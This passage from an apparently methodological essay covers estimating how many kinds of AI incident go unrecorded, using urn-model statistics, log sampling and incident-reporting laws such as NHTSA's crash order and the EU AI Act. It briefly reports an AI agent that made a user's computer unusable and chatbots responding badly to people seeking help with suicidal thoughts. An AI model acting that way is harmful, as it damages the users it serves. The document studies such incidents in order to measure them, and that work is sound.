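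A better second source would not depend on journalists. It could be insurance claims, hospital records, or official collision reports like those in the California comparison. It could also help estimate R, the ratio of the reporting probability for listed kinds to that for unlisted kinds. Suppose an insurer's files contain 200 incidents of listed kinds, 100 of which are in the AIID, and seven incidents of unlisted kinds, two of which are in the AIID. The reporting probabilities are 50% and 29%, so R is about 1.75. But with only seven incidents of unlisted kinds, the second probability could be anywhere from 4% to 71%, which puts R between 0.7 and 14.

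### Kinds that one database has and the other lacks

Capture–recapture estimates the number of missing incidents, but the unseen share depends on missing kinds. Hampton and Lladser (2012), in *Estimation of Distribution Overlap of Urn Models*, consider two urns, x and y. They estimate the probability that a ball drawn from x has a colour that does not appear among k balls drawn from y. If colour i has proportion p(i) in urn x and q(i) in urn y, this probability is

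θ(k) = Σ p(i) × (1 − q(i))^k.

Each term is the chance of drawing colour i from x, multiplied by the chance that all k draws from y miss it. If the two urns are identical, θ(k) is the average unseen share after k draws.

When the analyst uses every draw from y, the estimate is the fraction of x's draws whose colour does not appear among y's draws. When the analyst uses only k draws from y, the estimate is the average of this fraction over every possible selection of k draws. Hampton and Lladser prove that no other unbiased estimate has a smaller variance.

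To use this on AI incidents, one team would label both databases with the same list of kinds. Suppose the team labels 500 incidents from the OECD monitor and 1,500 from the AIID, and 40 of the 500 are of kinds absent from the AIID. The estimate is 40/500, or 8%. Its standard error is

√(0.08 × 0.92/499) = 1.2 percentage points,

so the approximate 95% interval is 5.6% to 10.4%. If the AIID's own later entries suggested an unseen share of only 2%, the team would have good evidence that the OECD monitor draws on a different mix of harms.

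The calculation should run in both directions, because the share of AIID incidents whose kinds are missing from the OECD monitor may be quite different from the share of OECD incidents whose kinds are missing from the AIID. Anyone can download the whole AIID, but the OECD's website exports at most 100 results at a time, so Mengesha and colleagues had to combine several downloads.

The 8% does not mean that the AIID could never record those harms. Hampton and Lladser prove that no unbiased estimate exists for the share of balls in one urn whose colours are absent from the other. Suppose every ball in urn x is red. If urn y has no red balls, the share is 100%, but if one ball in a million in y is red, the share is zero. We could not tell these cases apart with a sample of realistic size.

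They suggest checking whether the estimate is still falling as k grows. In one of their comparisons, 5% of the bacteria in a skin sample from behind an ear were of types missing from 5,739 bacteria in a sample of dental plaque. That figure was still falling steadily as they used more of the plaque sample, so the share of skin bacteria whose types are completely absent from plaque may be much smaller.

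In the AI example, suppose that another 30 of the 500 OECD incidents are of kinds that appear exactly once in the AIID. Removing one AIID entry at random would raise the estimate by an average of 30/(500 × 1,500), or 0.004 percentage points. Since the decline slows as the record grows, 100 more entries should lower the 8% estimate by no more than about 0.4 percentage points, so most of the gap would remain for a long time.

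A small gap would be less informative, because two databases that read the same newspapers can lack the same kinds.

### Sampling conversations instead of waiting for reports

An AI company could draw conversations at random from one product's logs and have reviewers decide which ones were harmful and how. Random selection makes the draws independent, and choosing a single past period fixes the proportions. The logs also include conversations that nobody complained about. All three conditions of the urn model therefore hold for harms that reviewers can recognise in those logs.

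If reviewers find 300 harmful cases and all are of listed kinds, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the share of harmful cases outside the list. If three of the 300 are outside the list, the Clopper–Pearson interval for that share is 0.2% to 2.9%.

Finding 300 harmful cases takes the most work. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, reviewers have to read about 300,000. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person.

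A company would probably use an AI model to pick out suspicious conversations first, but a filter built around known harms can miss unfamiliar ones. Suppose the filter flags 3,000 of the 300,000 conversations, including 270 of the 300 harmful ones. Reviewers read the flagged conversations, find that all 270 harmful ones are of listed kinds, and report an upper limit of 1.1% for the share of harmful conversations that are of unlisted kinds. If the 30 that the filter missed are all of unlisted kinds, the true share is 10%. Checking another 3,000 conversations from the unflagged remainder would find only 0.3 harmful ones on average.

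Reviewers can find harmful cases by reading fewer conversations if they sample topics where harm is common. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American users had about 12 million conversations with chatbots in 2025 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and that the chatbot responded badly in about 4 million. Reviewers could therefore expect 300 harmful cases from about 900 such conversations. But most of these cases would be of one kind, and the sample would miss harms in other logs on topics nobody thought to include.

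Logs also leave out much of what makes an event an incident. They rarely show whether a user acted on bad advice. A company may have a record of someone generating a voice, but not of the phone call in which that person used it to defraud a pensioner. Some harms develop over thousands of messages, so reviewers may need to sample a user's whole history instead of single conversations. When people run a downloadable model on their own computers, the developer has no logs.

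Investigating incidents that involve AI agents requires more than the text of the conversation. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that had access to a user's computer and made changes that left it unusable. They recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools so that investigators can request them.

According to Santoro, most electronic health records do not mark which decisions involved AI, so a hospital cannot draw a random sample of AI-assisted decisions. Better logging would solve this, but reviewers would still need a comparison with unassisted care to tell whether AI had caused a bad outcome.

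### What reporting laws provide

Laws can make reporting more complete without giving outsiders access to private conversations. The table shows the status of four such laws at the end of 2026. The entries on publication and on who must report under the last three laws follow Mengesha and colleagues. The European dates come from *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of recent amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

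| Law | Status | Who must report | Are the reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Current version took effect in June 2025 | 106 named vehicle companies | Yes, with redactions |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Rules for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | In force | A handful of frontier AI developers | No duty to publish |
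| New York, RAISE Act | Applies from 2027 | A handful of frontier AI developers | No duty to publish |

#### The US crash order

Of the four, only the crash order produces anything like the data that the exact interval needs. Under the order, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a system that helps a human driver with both steering and speed, was active within 30 seconds of the crash. According to NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency will keep the order in its current form, is asking the White House budget office to renew its approval for three years, and plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

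NHTSA expects about 9,100 initial crash reports a year. If 1% of crashes were of unlisted kinds, one year of reports would be nearly enough for an interval whose upper end is 1.5 times its lower end. The AIID would need 26 years to collect enough reports for the same interval. The NHTSA estimate would apply only to crashes, but that might be what an insurer of driverless cars wants.

Reporting is still unequal. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against treating the records as statistically representative, because some cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while other manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them. Automated driving systems usually record more data than driver-assistance systems, so an analyst could use only crashes involving automated driving systems. NHTSA expects about 5,400 of these a year.

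The reporting thresholds also changed in June 2025. For example, a minor crash in which another vehicle hits an automated one now counts only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. An analyst should not combine reports from before and after that date. The order does not cover near misses, which NHTSA declined to add because of the burden on companies. It also does not collect mileage, so anyone reweighting by exposure has to find mileage data elsewhere.

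NHTSA publishes the data every month, but companies can ask it to withhold the written description of a crash as confidential. This is a serious loss, since an analyst would use the description to decide whether a crash was of a new kind. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same concern about what the public can learn from the redacted records.

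#### Europe, California and New York

Article 73 requires reports of "serious incidents" to national authorities. In April 2026, Santoro expected reporting to begin in August. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, says the postponed provisions define the legal framework for high-risk systems, so Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports before December 2027.

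The reports will also be spread across national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which will receive some of them under the amended Act, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a duty to combine them, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Regulators can also ask companies directly. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (November 2026) that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

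New York's law, like California's SB 53, covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, so an ordinary voice-cloning fraud would not qualify. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, SB 53 also creates a public hotline, which could bring in reports that companies would not make. But unless the records are published, only the state could compute an interval.

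A reporting law would be more useful for estimating the unseen share if it included an open category for serious harms that fit none of its definitions. For each incident, analysts would need the date, the type of system and a description detailed enough to identify the kind of harm. They would also need regular figures on how much people use each type of system.

### What to publish with an interval

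Until such data exist, readers can judge an interval only if the analyst states what went into it. The table lists the necessary items, filled in for the earlier worked example with invented dates.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Kind list and its date | 40 named kinds, fixed on 31 December 2025 |
| Labelling rules | One kind per incident, defined by the harm and what the AI system did to cause it; a second person checked every new kind |
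| Window | Entries added from 1 January to 30 September 2026, in order of entry |
| k and r | k = 350 and r = 7, with r chosen in advance |
| Constants and random seed | a = 2.483 and b = 12.415, with the seed published before the count |
| Weights, if any | None; the deployment mix is that of the window |
| Interval | 0.7% to 3.5%, with 95% probability under the urn model |
| Assumed range of R | 0.5 to 2, which widens the interval to between 0.4% and 6.9% |
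| Population | The first interval is for incidents that reach the AIID, the wider one for all incidents |
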